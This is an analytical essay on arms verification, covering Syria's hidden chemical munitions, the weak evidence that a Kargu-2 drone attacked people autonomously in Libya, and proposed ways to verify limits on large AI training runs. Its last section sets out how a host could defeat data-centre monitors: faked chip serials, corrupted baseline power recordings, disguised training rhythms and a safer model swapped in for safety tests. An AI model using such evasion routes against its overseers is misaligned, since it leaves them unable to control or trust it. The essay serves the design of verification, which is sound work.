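Syria had declared 26 locations. After Assad's fall, the OPCW said it had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in chemical weapons work. By late May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 locations, and it appeared that Syria should have declared at least four of them.

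The visits have been slow and sometimes dangerous. Some sites are mined, and the UK government's *This is a window of opportunity* (2025) blamed Israeli military action for delaying deployments. The OPCW withdrew its staff in March 2026 because of fighting in the region and sent a new team in early May.

Even before that, inspectors had found physical evidence. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained one chemical warfare agent in August 2025 and a second in January 2026, though the OPCW did not name either. But even a cooperative government can lose evidence. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

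### The weapons found in May 2026

The team that arrived in May visited undeclared sites in northern coastal and central Syria. It found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), an advocacy group, reports a total of more than 70 rockets and bombs. It also lists ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, a stabiliser that investigators had earlier treated as a chemical signature of the government's sarin.

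Military Times reported that the bombs were the type used at Ltamenah in March 2017 and Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and that the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. The United States identified them as M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets in the Security Council debate transcribed in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

In June Syria amended the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage sites, at al-Qutayfa and Homs. The new government uses the storage sites to hold the finds until it can destroy them, so these two sites should not count as places that Assad's government concealed.

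In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014. The total was still 42 on 24 November, when the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, addressed its member states. According to the Syrian state news agency SANA, she also said that a team had identified more equipment in early November, probably for making or using chemical weapons. The work may now slow down. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that Dallafior told staff the OPCW would pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, because its largest contributor, the United States, had not paid in full.

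#### What the match proves

Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said in September that he had "reasonable doubts" about attributing the finds to Assad's government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). He pointed out that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war and that Islamic State had used chemical weapons.

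Both points are true, but they do little to explain the bombs, because a group without aircraft has no reason to stockpile M4000s. They explain the rockets better, since anyone with a launcher could fire them and they could have changed hands. Even so, much of the coast stayed under government control throughout the war.

The finds make it much harder to argue that rebels built the Ghouta rockets themselves, but they do not show who fired a particular rocket or on whose orders. They add almost no evidence about Douma and Kafr Zeita, where the weapon was a chlorine cylinder.

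Britain claimed too much in the other direction. Its representative said the discovery "demonstrates unequivocally" that Assad lied when he denied having an active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. The empty bombs show that he kept weapons he should have declared, but they could be leftovers from before 2014. The sarin attacks of 2017 are better evidence that the programme was still active, and the captured documents may eventually prove stronger.

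### What inspectors got right, and what they missed

| What outsiders said while Syria obstructed them | What the opened sites have shown | How long the answer took |
|---|---|---|
| The bombed building was very likely a reactor (2011) | It was, and Syria had made fuel for it | 19 years from the raid |
| Syria's chemical declaration was not accurate and complete (from 2014) | An undeclared production facility, a nerve-agent ingredient and dozens of munitions | About 12 years |
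| Syrian forces used sarin at Ghouta (2013), Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun (2017) | The same types of rocket and bomb at undeclared sites | Almost 13 years for Ghouta, nine for the others |
| Several hundred tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for (2023) | Two agents in buried barrels, but nothing close to that quantity | Still open |

The IAEA had correctly identified the building as a reactor, and even the type of reactor, but it could not find the fuel from outside. A nearly finished reactor needs fuel, so the 2011 assessment implied that Syria either had tens of tonnes of uranium metal or expected to get it. But uranium is so dense that all 73 tonnes in the store, packed solid, would fill less than four cubic metres, and satellite images could not show boxes behind an interior wall. The agency learned of the store only when the new government disclosed it.

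The OPCW was also right that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but that claim was easier to get right, since one hidden bomb would make it true. The finds confirm that Syria concealed weapons but don't show how many. The missing agent could still be in the ground or could have been used in attacks. It could also have been poured away without records, which the Iraq Survey Group concluded had happened to much of Iraq's stock.

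The visits so far also do not show how large the hidden programme was, because inspectors first went to places that seemed important and that they could reach safely, rather than choosing sites at random. About one in five of the places they had visited by May looked declarable. That would mean about 20 if the same share held for 100 sites, but the share could easily be different among the remaining sites.

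In June 2023 the OPCW reported that it had no reasonable grounds to conclude that anyone had used toxic chemicals in two alleged attacks at Kharbit Massasneh in 2017. Because its inspectors did not endorse every accusation against Assad, the OPCW's findings against Syria are somewhat more believable.

Syria's two files are a small sample for judging inspectors in general. If a reader thinks a body's firm findings are equally likely to be right 90 per cent or 60 per cent of the time, one confirmed finding raises the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 60 per cent. The main findings on Syria by the IAEA and the OPCW each justify roughly that increase in confidence in the body that made them. In Iraq, too, the inspectors' cautious statements proved more accurate than the American and British claims about stockpiles.

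### The new government's interests

The new government gains from exposing its predecessor. The IAEA has closed its case, the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, and Syria is holding 18 suspects for trial. Al-Sharaa also has a more personal stake. He led Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that controlled Khan Shaykhun at the time of the 2017 attack, and Assad's government and Russia blamed rebels for the deaths there.

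The possibility of planted evidence matters very little for the reactor, because no Syrian armed group could have manufactured 55 tonnes of nuclear fuel. A few dozen empty bombs would be much easier to move, and 17 months passed between Assad's fall and their discovery. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone planted them. Inspectors can test the possibility by checking the munitions against the captured documents, which by then numbered more than 100,000, according to Syria's foreign minister.

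The government's interests may also change. So far, each discovery has embarrassed Assad and shown that Syria is cooperating. But Syria wants to close the chemical file, and further finds will increasingly raise questions about why the government's own forces had not secured the sites. In June, China was already calling for a swift end to the matter, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. If Syria announces that nothing is left, inspectors will need to check that claim at least as carefully as they checked the finds.

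Destroying the weapons makes Syria safer but can destroy evidence. The OPCW says any plan for quick destruction on site must preserve evidence of past use. Before the remaining munitions are destroyed, investigators could compare their markings with fragments from Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun, and compare impurities in the newly found ingredient with those in sarin samples from the attacks. A close match could link the hidden stock to a particular attack, which matching the type of bomb or rocket alone cannot do.

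## Claims about the use of autonomous weapons

Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention merely by keeping undeclared bombs, so inspectors could establish the breach by finding them. Many proposed rules on military AI are harder to check because they restrict how a weapon is used, not who has it. In *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová reprints a 2021 proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. The ICRC defines these as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. A soldier could use the same drone in ways that obey or break such a ban, so inspectors could not establish a breach just by finding the drone.

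### What wreckage can show

Investigators can often identify a drone from its fragments, but the fragments rarely show whether a person or the software chose the target. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar problem in arms inspection, where two Russian missiles looked identical from the outside but only one was banned. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, but no such measurement distinguishes two drones of the same model when a person chooses the target for one and software chooses it for the other.

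The degree of human involvement also varies. An operator may steer a drone until it hits, or may mark a truck on a screen and leave the software to follow it, even if the radio link fails. The operator may also send the drone to an area and let the software attack anything that fits a stored description. The software chooses the target only in this last case. Radio silence before a strike is weak evidence of autonomy, because a drone following a truck that an operator marked may also be out of radio contact.

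| What investigators need to know | What could show it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model of drone it was | Wreckage, serial numbers, videos | Anyone who reaches the site |
| What its software could do | A copy of the installed version | The manufacturer and the user |
| What it was free to do on that flight | The settings for the mission | The user |
| Whether a person chose the target | Command records, screen recordings, the operator's testimony | The user |

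Outside investigators have the best chance of checking whether a drone operated autonomously if it crashed without exploding. Its memory may still contain the software and settings, but whoever recovered it, often the side it was used against, could have altered them.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In April 2019 the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-recognised government. Turkey supplied the government with weapons despite a UN arms embargo. The weapons included the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. STM, a Turkish state-owned company, makes the drone.

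The UN Panel of Experts on Libya monitors the embargo for the Security Council. Two sentences in its 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) made headlines. The panel wrote that after the government went on the offensive in March 2020, convoys and retreating Haftar forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It also mentioned other loitering munitions, weapons that circle an area until they find a target. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

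The word "or" means that ordinary, remotely piloted drones may have hit any particular convoy. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do. In its account of the fighting, the panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target without an operator or had killed anyone, and it gave no date or place for a Kargu-2 strike. The panel did mention "significant casualties", but it was referring to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, took the phrase to mean Haftar's troops.

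#### The panel's evidence

A single footnote gives the sources for the panel's whole account of how foreign weapons changed the war. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. A reader cannot tell which of these, if any, supports the sentence about programming.

The panel documented other matters much better. It reported that the cargo ship *Bana* had carried howitzers and anti-aircraft guns from Turkey to Tripoli. Its evidence was written testimony from three crew members, photographs of the weapons on board, a fuel receipt from Tripoli's port and a record of when the ship's tracking signal stopped.

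The panel's job explains much of this difference. Turkey broke the embargo by sending the Kargu-2 to Libya, regardless of who or what chose its targets. In its table of violations, the panel listed the drone simply as a "loitering munition" that it had identified on 27 May 2020.

The panel could have established from images or wreckage that the drone was in Libya, and could have read STM's advertising. It might also have learned how the drone was operating from a confidential source, such as an operator or someone who had intercepted its signals, but it did not report having one. It could not have learned this from exploded drones, and was unlikely to learn it from Turkey, which gave no detailed answers to its questions about arms supplies. The panel's members travelled to Libya in late November 2020, almost six months after Haftar's forces retreated from Tripoli.

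### How the press reported a first autonomous killing

The panel's report drew little attention until late May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether any soldiers had died. Other outlets went further. The headline of Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* added that the drone had acted with no human input. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* attributed its headline to the UN report, although the panel had not called anything a first. The EurAsian Times put "human control" in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in the panel's account of the fighting.

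Specialists disagreed about how much to read into the wording. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* identifies Zachary Kallenborn as one of the first writers to report the passage. He thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning in the attack, but accepted that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether a person or the software controls it. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, replied that the drone could be used autonomously "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He pointed out that rockets and howitzers were hitting the same troops, which makes it hard to attribute any deaths to one weapon.

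There was also no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives onto any enemy radar it detects. If the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon, the Kargu-2 was not the first. Kallenborn responded that the two differ because image-recognition software might mistake a child for a soldier, whereas a child does not carry a military radar. The new element in Libya would have been the use of AI to select people as targets, and the panel's evidence for that was particularly weak.

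In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu called the debate about a first killing by an autonomous weapon misguided. He thought a more important question was whether the drone could recognise soldiers who were wounded or surrendering, which is a real concern when it is used against retreating troops. In his view, existing law already covers such weapons, and commanders can comply by restricting where and when a drone operates unsupervised. He is right that an attack's legality does not depend on whether it was the first of its kind. But investigators would need the drone's mission settings to check whether a commander set those restrictions, just as they would to check whether the drone was acting autonomously.

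#### The Turkish denials

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike (The EurAsian Times). İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order and that there was "no possibility" of what the panel described (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). STM's current product page, *KARGU*, describes the navigation as fully autonomous but the strike as "fully performed by the operator".

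In 2021, however, STM advertised machine-learning algorithms on the drone that could respond to targets such as vehicles and people. More recently, STM called a version that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous", but the same announcement described a test strike "under operator control".

A company has reason to exaggerate a drone's autonomy when selling it and to play that autonomy down when people allege that the drone killed someone. STM would probably have issued the same denial whether or not it was true, and a current web page is poor evidence of which software the drones ran in Libya in 2020. An authentic mission file from that spring would be better evidence than all these statements. Without one, it has not been established whether a Kargu-2 chose and killed a person in Libya.

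### Gaza and Iran, 2026

UN investigators examined precision attacks in Gaza and Iran in 2026. Some coverage linked the Gaza inquiry to AI, but the main reported findings of both inquiries concern human decisions and do not depend on what any software did.

In June 2026 the UN commission of inquiry on the occupied Palestinian territory accused Israeli forces of deliberately shooting children in Gaza, including with quadcopters, small drones that can carry guns. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Independent U.N.-commissioned experts accuse Israel of targeting Gaza children, repeat genocide claim* (2026), the commission identified the army divisions in the area and the munitions. Doctors told the commission that autopsies often showed a single gunshot wound, which they said indicated careful aim. The commission concluded that the harm to children amounted to war crimes and genocide. Israel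 called the report a "libelous sham" and said its claims were unverified.

National Herald's *Israel using sophisticated drones and AI to target and kill Palestinian children* mentions AI in its title, but the evidence it quotes is about cameras, night vision and an aiming system more accurate than a human sniper. It also quotes an Israeli soldier describing how people watch a screen and drop the bomb, which suggests that a person chose the target. Investigators cannot tell from a precise wound whether software selected the victim, because software that only steadies the gun could produce the same wound.

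Even attributing a shot to a drone can be difficult. The commission's chair, Srinivasan Muralidhar, described a ten-day-old baby killed by a shot through the roof of a tent. The commission attributed the shot to an Israeli quadcopter. JNS's *UN commission chair says IDF ‘presence’ cited as basis*, an article hostile to the commission, objects that the commission relied on images of the bullet, without independent forensic evidence that a drone had fired it. The hole in the roof suggests that the bullet came from above, but a falling stray bullet could also have made it. The bullet's angle and speed might show whether it was a stray or was fired from a drone.

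The UN mission on Iran reported in September 2026 on a missile strike that hit a girls' primary school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. More than 160 people died, 123 of them children under 13, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. The United States did not answer the mission's requests. The mission attributed the strike to the United States largely because the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other party to the war had.

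The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and not hit by a stray missile, because it had been hit at least twice. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the finding as a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

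Repeated hits are good evidence that the missiles went where someone sent them, but they do not show why the school was on the target list. An outdated map, an analyst's mistake and a bad suggestion from software would all cause the same damage, and the United States holds the records that could distinguish them. The mission could still find recklessness, because commanders have to verify a target wherever the suggestion came from.

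Researchers can also look for patterns across many strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the United States introduced AI into its targeting, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. Such a comparison can test a government's claim that AI protects civilians, but it cannot show whether AI selected a particular target. A rise in harm may also have other causes, such as looser rules for strikes.

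### Records that would make a claim checkable

A treaty could require armed forces to create the necessary records before anyone makes an accusation. For each flight, the control station would save the drone's serial number and software version, whether it was free to choose its own targets, what kinds of target it could attack, the area and period it was limited to, and every command from the operator. Most of this information exists before launch, so it would survive the drone's explosion. If the radio link failed, the station would have no record of the last seconds, but the saved settings would still show whether the drone had been free to choose its own targets.

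The accused party would hold these logs and could rewrite them. To guard against this, the armed forces could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside body. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the logs from the code, but changing a single character in the logs would produce a different code. Comparing the codes would therefore expose later editing, but it would not show whether a log was falsified on the day or never made.

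Investigators could look for missing logs by requesting the log of each drone whose serial number they found on wreckage. If an army had failed to log one flight in ten and investigators recovered serial numbers from 20 drones at random, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one missing log. The chance would be lower if the army removed the numbers from the drones it used for its worst attacks.

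The manufacturer or the army would also have to keep a copy of every software version. Independent engineers could run the version named in the log on test footage and see whether it selects people without a command. That could disprove a claim like Demir's that an attack without a command is impossible. The engineers would still need the log to show that the software did this in a particular attack.

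These records would help little unless armies had a duty to produce them. Almost every army keeps its weapons software secret, so the duty should be one that an innocent army could easily meet. Engineers could examine a drone's log on the army's premises and report only whether the drone was free to choose its own target at a particular time.

#### Military objections

The most serious objection is secrecy. An enemy who learns how the software recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one. Chemical inspectors can test a swab without learning anything about a missile's guidance, but engineers who test targeting software inevitably learn how it behaves. Armies could delay the tests until the software was out of service, but the finding would then come much later. The objection is far weaker for a log entry that shows only the time and the mode.

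Commanders may also object that recorders add weight and that extra radio signals give away a drone's position. A log at the control station avoids both problems for a single drone, but it works less well for swarms. STM advertises a swarm in which each drone can make its own decisions without a central command unit. Investigators could use the launch settings to establish what such a swarm was allowed to attack, but they couldn't tell which drone chose which target unless the drones carried recorders that survived.

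Some officers will fear that prosecutors could use the logs against them, but logs can also clear people of false accusations. If Turkey's account of the Kargu-2 is true, a protected log could have supported it in 2021, when Turkey could offer only denials.

The objection that honest armies would carry the burden while others ignored it is harder to answer. Exporting states could require manufacturers to build logging into the drones they sell. That requirement would have covered the Kargu-2, but not drones that an armed group assembles from commercial parts and downloaded software.

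Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for binding limits on military AI, and discuss voluntary transparency measures as another tool. These measures could help armies agree on what a log should contain, but an accused government could stop following them.

States could instead choose a rule that investigators can check with fewer secret records. They could ban the use in populated areas of any drone model that can choose its own targets, even when a person is steering it. Investigators could then establish a breach from the wreckage and its location, if they could also show who launched the drone. Armies would object that the rule also forbids careful manual use of a small drone, which may endanger fewer civilians than the artillery they would use instead.

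## Verifying what declared data centres are doing

A limit on large AI training runs would be easier to check than a rule about who chooses a drone's target, because a large run uses thousands of specialised chips for months. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. The developer then uses the finished model to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference. Both can run on the same chips, so inspectors cannot tell them apart just by looking at the hardware.

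Suppose several states agree to limit large training runs and declare their data centres. At each declared site, inspectors would need to confirm that the chips are where the state said they were, that nobody is using them for forbidden training, and that the model the developer submitted for safety tests is the one it uses. Most of the evidence on whether inspectors could do this comes from prototypes, simulations and expert judgement.

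*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposed six layers of verification, each meant to reveal a violation by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure things like power use, combined with re-running some of the work. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The plan covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and smaller violations could escape most of the layers.

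If three layers each independently missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But the technical layers are not fully independent, because all three require inspectors to have an accurate list of the chips on the site and to know that nobody has tampered with the equipment. A host that falsified the list could weaken all three layers at once.

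### Visits and chip counts

The host gives inspectors a register listing the serial number of each of its chips. Inspectors count the chips, check a random sample of serial numbers and install cameras, so that they would notice if someone moved chips out between visits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that this could start within a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors.

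Serial numbers can be faked. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the alleged scheme, in which dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers replaced machines that had already left the country. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can guard against this by checking their guides' identities beforehand and by having the sampled machines switched on. A working chip can also sign a message with a secret key stored inside it, which a dummy server cannot do.

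Remote inspections are cheaper than visits but easier to fake. An inspector can direct a live video tour from abroad, but the host might substitute AI-generated footage, so the inspector has to make unpredictable requests, such as asking for a particular rack to be opened. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest demanding that the owner deliver a few randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would cause little disruption, since data centres already replace chips that fail. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its chips a year.

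All these checks establish where the chips are. The host can still withhold everything about what they are doing.

### What a random sample can show

No inspectorate could examine every chip or every hour of work in a large data centre, so nearly every method depends on sampling. If a share *p* of the chips is misused and inspectors check *k* chips at random, the chance of catching at least one misused chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If 1 per cent of the chips are misused, for example, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

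| Share of chips misused | Chance of a catch with 300 checks | Chance of a catch with 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

If a data centre has many more chips than inspectors sample, its size hardly affects the number of checks needed to find a forbidden run that uses a given share of the chips. In a site with 100,000 chips, about 60 random checks would find a run on 5,000 of them, or 5 per cent, with 95 per cent probability. Sampling therefore works well against the large runs that an agreement would target, but poorly against small ones.

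These figures assume that inspectors choose which chips to check at random, and that the host cannot predict or influence the choice. A host that can do either will move the forbidden work to chips that the inspectors will not check.

These figures also depend on a reliable test. If the test detects misuse only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of catching a violation on 1 per cent of chips, instead of 95 per cent. The chance falls by the same amount if the chips do forbidden work only half the time and each check covers a single moment. If the test also wrongly flags one compliant chip in 100, a fully compliant site will produce at least one false alarm in 95 per cent of inspections of this size, so inspectors need a second, different test before they accuse anyone.

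The last assumption is that the register is complete. Inspectors sample chips from the register, so the sample will never include an unlisted chip, however many checks they make.

### Asking a chip where it is

Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that takes two milliseconds shows that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the connection may be slow.

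The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If a host copied the key, another machine could answer from the declared site while the real chip worked elsewhere. A chip that is switched off or still in its crate cannot answer.

Engineers have built a basic location check for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing location software that will reportedly appear first on its later Blackwell chips. In March 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives less than $1 million over several years for set-up and maintenance, although both sources cite the same earlier study. Either amount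 is a tiny fraction of the price of the chips.

### Security features inside the chips

In principle, a chip could record its own work. A feature called secure boot lets the chip start only if its basic software is an approved version. That software could then keep a signed record of which code and data produced which model. Baker and colleagues think this would show inspectors a chip's activity more clearly than any other technical method, because the others infer that activity from outside the chip.

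The host owns the chips and may have designed or manufactured them too, so inspectors could be relying on evidence from hardware that the accused party built. Such features can also be insecure. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with software updates but usually cannot repair the hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

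Some existing chips already count the operations they perform, but their designers built the counters to help find faults, and whoever controls the chip's software can access them. Ansari considers them suitable for cooperative companies but the weakest option against a determined adversary.

Another design puts a small secure processor beside each AI chip and seals both in a box that disables the chip if someone opens it. Inspectors could fit this to chips already in use. The processor could be much simpler than the chip it monitors, so both sides could examine it more easily. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

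Ansari argues that the box only needs to show whether someone has opened it, as the IAEA's seals do, and doesn't have to withstand every attack. This goal is more realistic, but it works only if inspectors return regularly to check the box. A broken seal would also leave them with the same problem as a refusal, because it would prove interference without showing what the chips did afterwards.

### Monitoring the network

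In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas inference needs fast links only among a few dozen or a few hundred chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. The restriction would also hamper some permitted work, such as models that handle video.

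But developers are learning to train over slower connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet links. Those models are small by current standards, but an agreement that relied on slow cables would have to lower the permitted speed as training methods improved.

Inspectors could also record the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit where the data centre connects to the outside world and calculate a digital fingerprint of everything that passes, the same kind of code that could protect drone logs from editing. The host would keep the data and the inspectors would keep only the fingerprints. Later, the inspectors would pick some fingerprints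 at random, and the host would have to produce the matching data for examination in a secure facility. In the paper's example, if the host had falsely reported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing it.

The design also deals with the suspicion that inspectors' equipment might spy on the host. Glass splitters in the cable let the host see every signal the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

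The device records traffic in and out of the building. A secret training run could continue inside, though the host would struggle to send the finished model out through the monitored cables. Guards and cameras would have to stop anyone from carrying it out on a disk. Taps on the links between chips would reveal more about the training, but Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign hardware around the chips.

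### Measuring power

A power meter is attractive because inspectors can own it and clamp it to a cable, without relying on the host's chips or software. Training also produces a recognisable pattern in the building's power use, which rises while the chips calculate and falls while they pause to exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter for a whole facility could detect this rhythm. In simulated five-minute recordings, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. It raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the recordings without a large run. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so that rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site.

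Combining a day's recordings works better. Only one of eight ways to disguise training defeated the method, and its strongest form hid the training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. Over a day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false alarm for one honest run in 1,000. In small experiments, the disguise also meant that the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. A rich state might accept this, but it would have to occupy more chips or use them for longer, making the run easier to detect by other methods.

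These results come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet repeated them at a real one. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used real measurements, but only from a single chip running a small model. The method follows a suggestion by Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors first record the chip's electrical current while it does its declared work. A monitor later flags any current that looks different from that recording, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

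It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to monitor only a sample of chips or act only on anomalies that last longer and are more widespread.

The more serious weakness is the first recording. If the host includes training in it, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Leaving out legitimate work is easier to notice, because the monitor then raises constant alarms. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training themselves and checking for an alarm, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording. Inspectors need to treat the recording as carefully as a physical sample and control it from the moment they switch on the sensor.

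### Re-running sampled work

Inspectors can check a log in detail by repeating part of the training. During training, the host regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records the data and settings it uses between copies. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random. For each one, they start from the saved copy, repeat the work on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they arrive at the next copy. This takes far less computing than the original training.

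The host must commit to the records before it learns which intervals the inspectors will choose. Otherwise, it could prepare convincing records for only those intervals. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training, uses sealed records for this reason.

Even an honest host may fail to reproduce its own work exactly. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and small differences grow over many steps. *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for checking training, notes that exact repetition is hard in systems tuned for speed. Inspectors therefore have to accept approximate matches, but a wider tolerance leaves more room for false records. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors would need further tests to detect records of training that never took place. Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the model could in theory replace re-running,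 but they still require too much computation for large models.

Re-running a logged computation can show that its entry is correct, but not that the log is complete. To look for missing entries, inspectors must add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done, much as inspectors calculated material balances in North Korea and Iraq. A site with 10,000 chips running for 30 days has 7.2 million chip-hours available. If inspectors can account for the work only to within 5 per cent, the host could hide 360,000 chip-hours, equal to 500 chips working all month.

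The errors can be much larger than that. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a host declares a run of 10^25 operations, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 once repeats are counted. A third of the chips' work then looks unexplained, although the host has done nothing wrong. A dishonest host could also blame repeated calculations for work it wanted to hide. Power meters and network taps help because they give inspectors a separate estimate of how busy the chips were.

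### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer could submit a cautious model for safety tests and run a more dangerous one. To prevent this, inspectors take a fingerprint of the tested model's weights and code. Secure hardware then confirms that the machines serving users have loaded files with the same fingerprint. If inspectors do not trust that hardware, they can run a random sample of recorded requests through the tested model and compare its answers with those users received.

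Developers change their models often, and each change produces a new fingerprint. An agreement would therefore have to specify which changes require a new test. Otherwise inspectors would see many mismatches with innocent explanations and could miss a forbidden substitution among them.

Scher and Thiergart considered the basic method nearly solved in theory, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with the developer Anthropic and OpenMined. A match shows only that the model in use is the one that was tested, so inspectors could correctly verify a model with a dangerous ability that the safety test missed.

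### Keeping code and weights secret

Re-running someone's training requires the code, the data and the weights, but states and companies would not accept these checks if inspectors could take a copy of the model. Managed access, which lets a host cover unrelated equipment, does not help when the secret is what inspectors need to examine.

Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that each side secures against the other. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, so they know the tests run properly. The host controls the room around them, keeps them off the internet, blocks radio signals and checks everyone who leaves. The cluster can take in a lot of information but release only a short answer. If each test returns just "pass" or "fail", 1,000 tests reveal at most 125 bytes, while the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes.

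The other approach, confidential computing, uses chip features to keep data encrypted except inside a program that both sides have approved. It needs less building work but again depends on trusting the chip.

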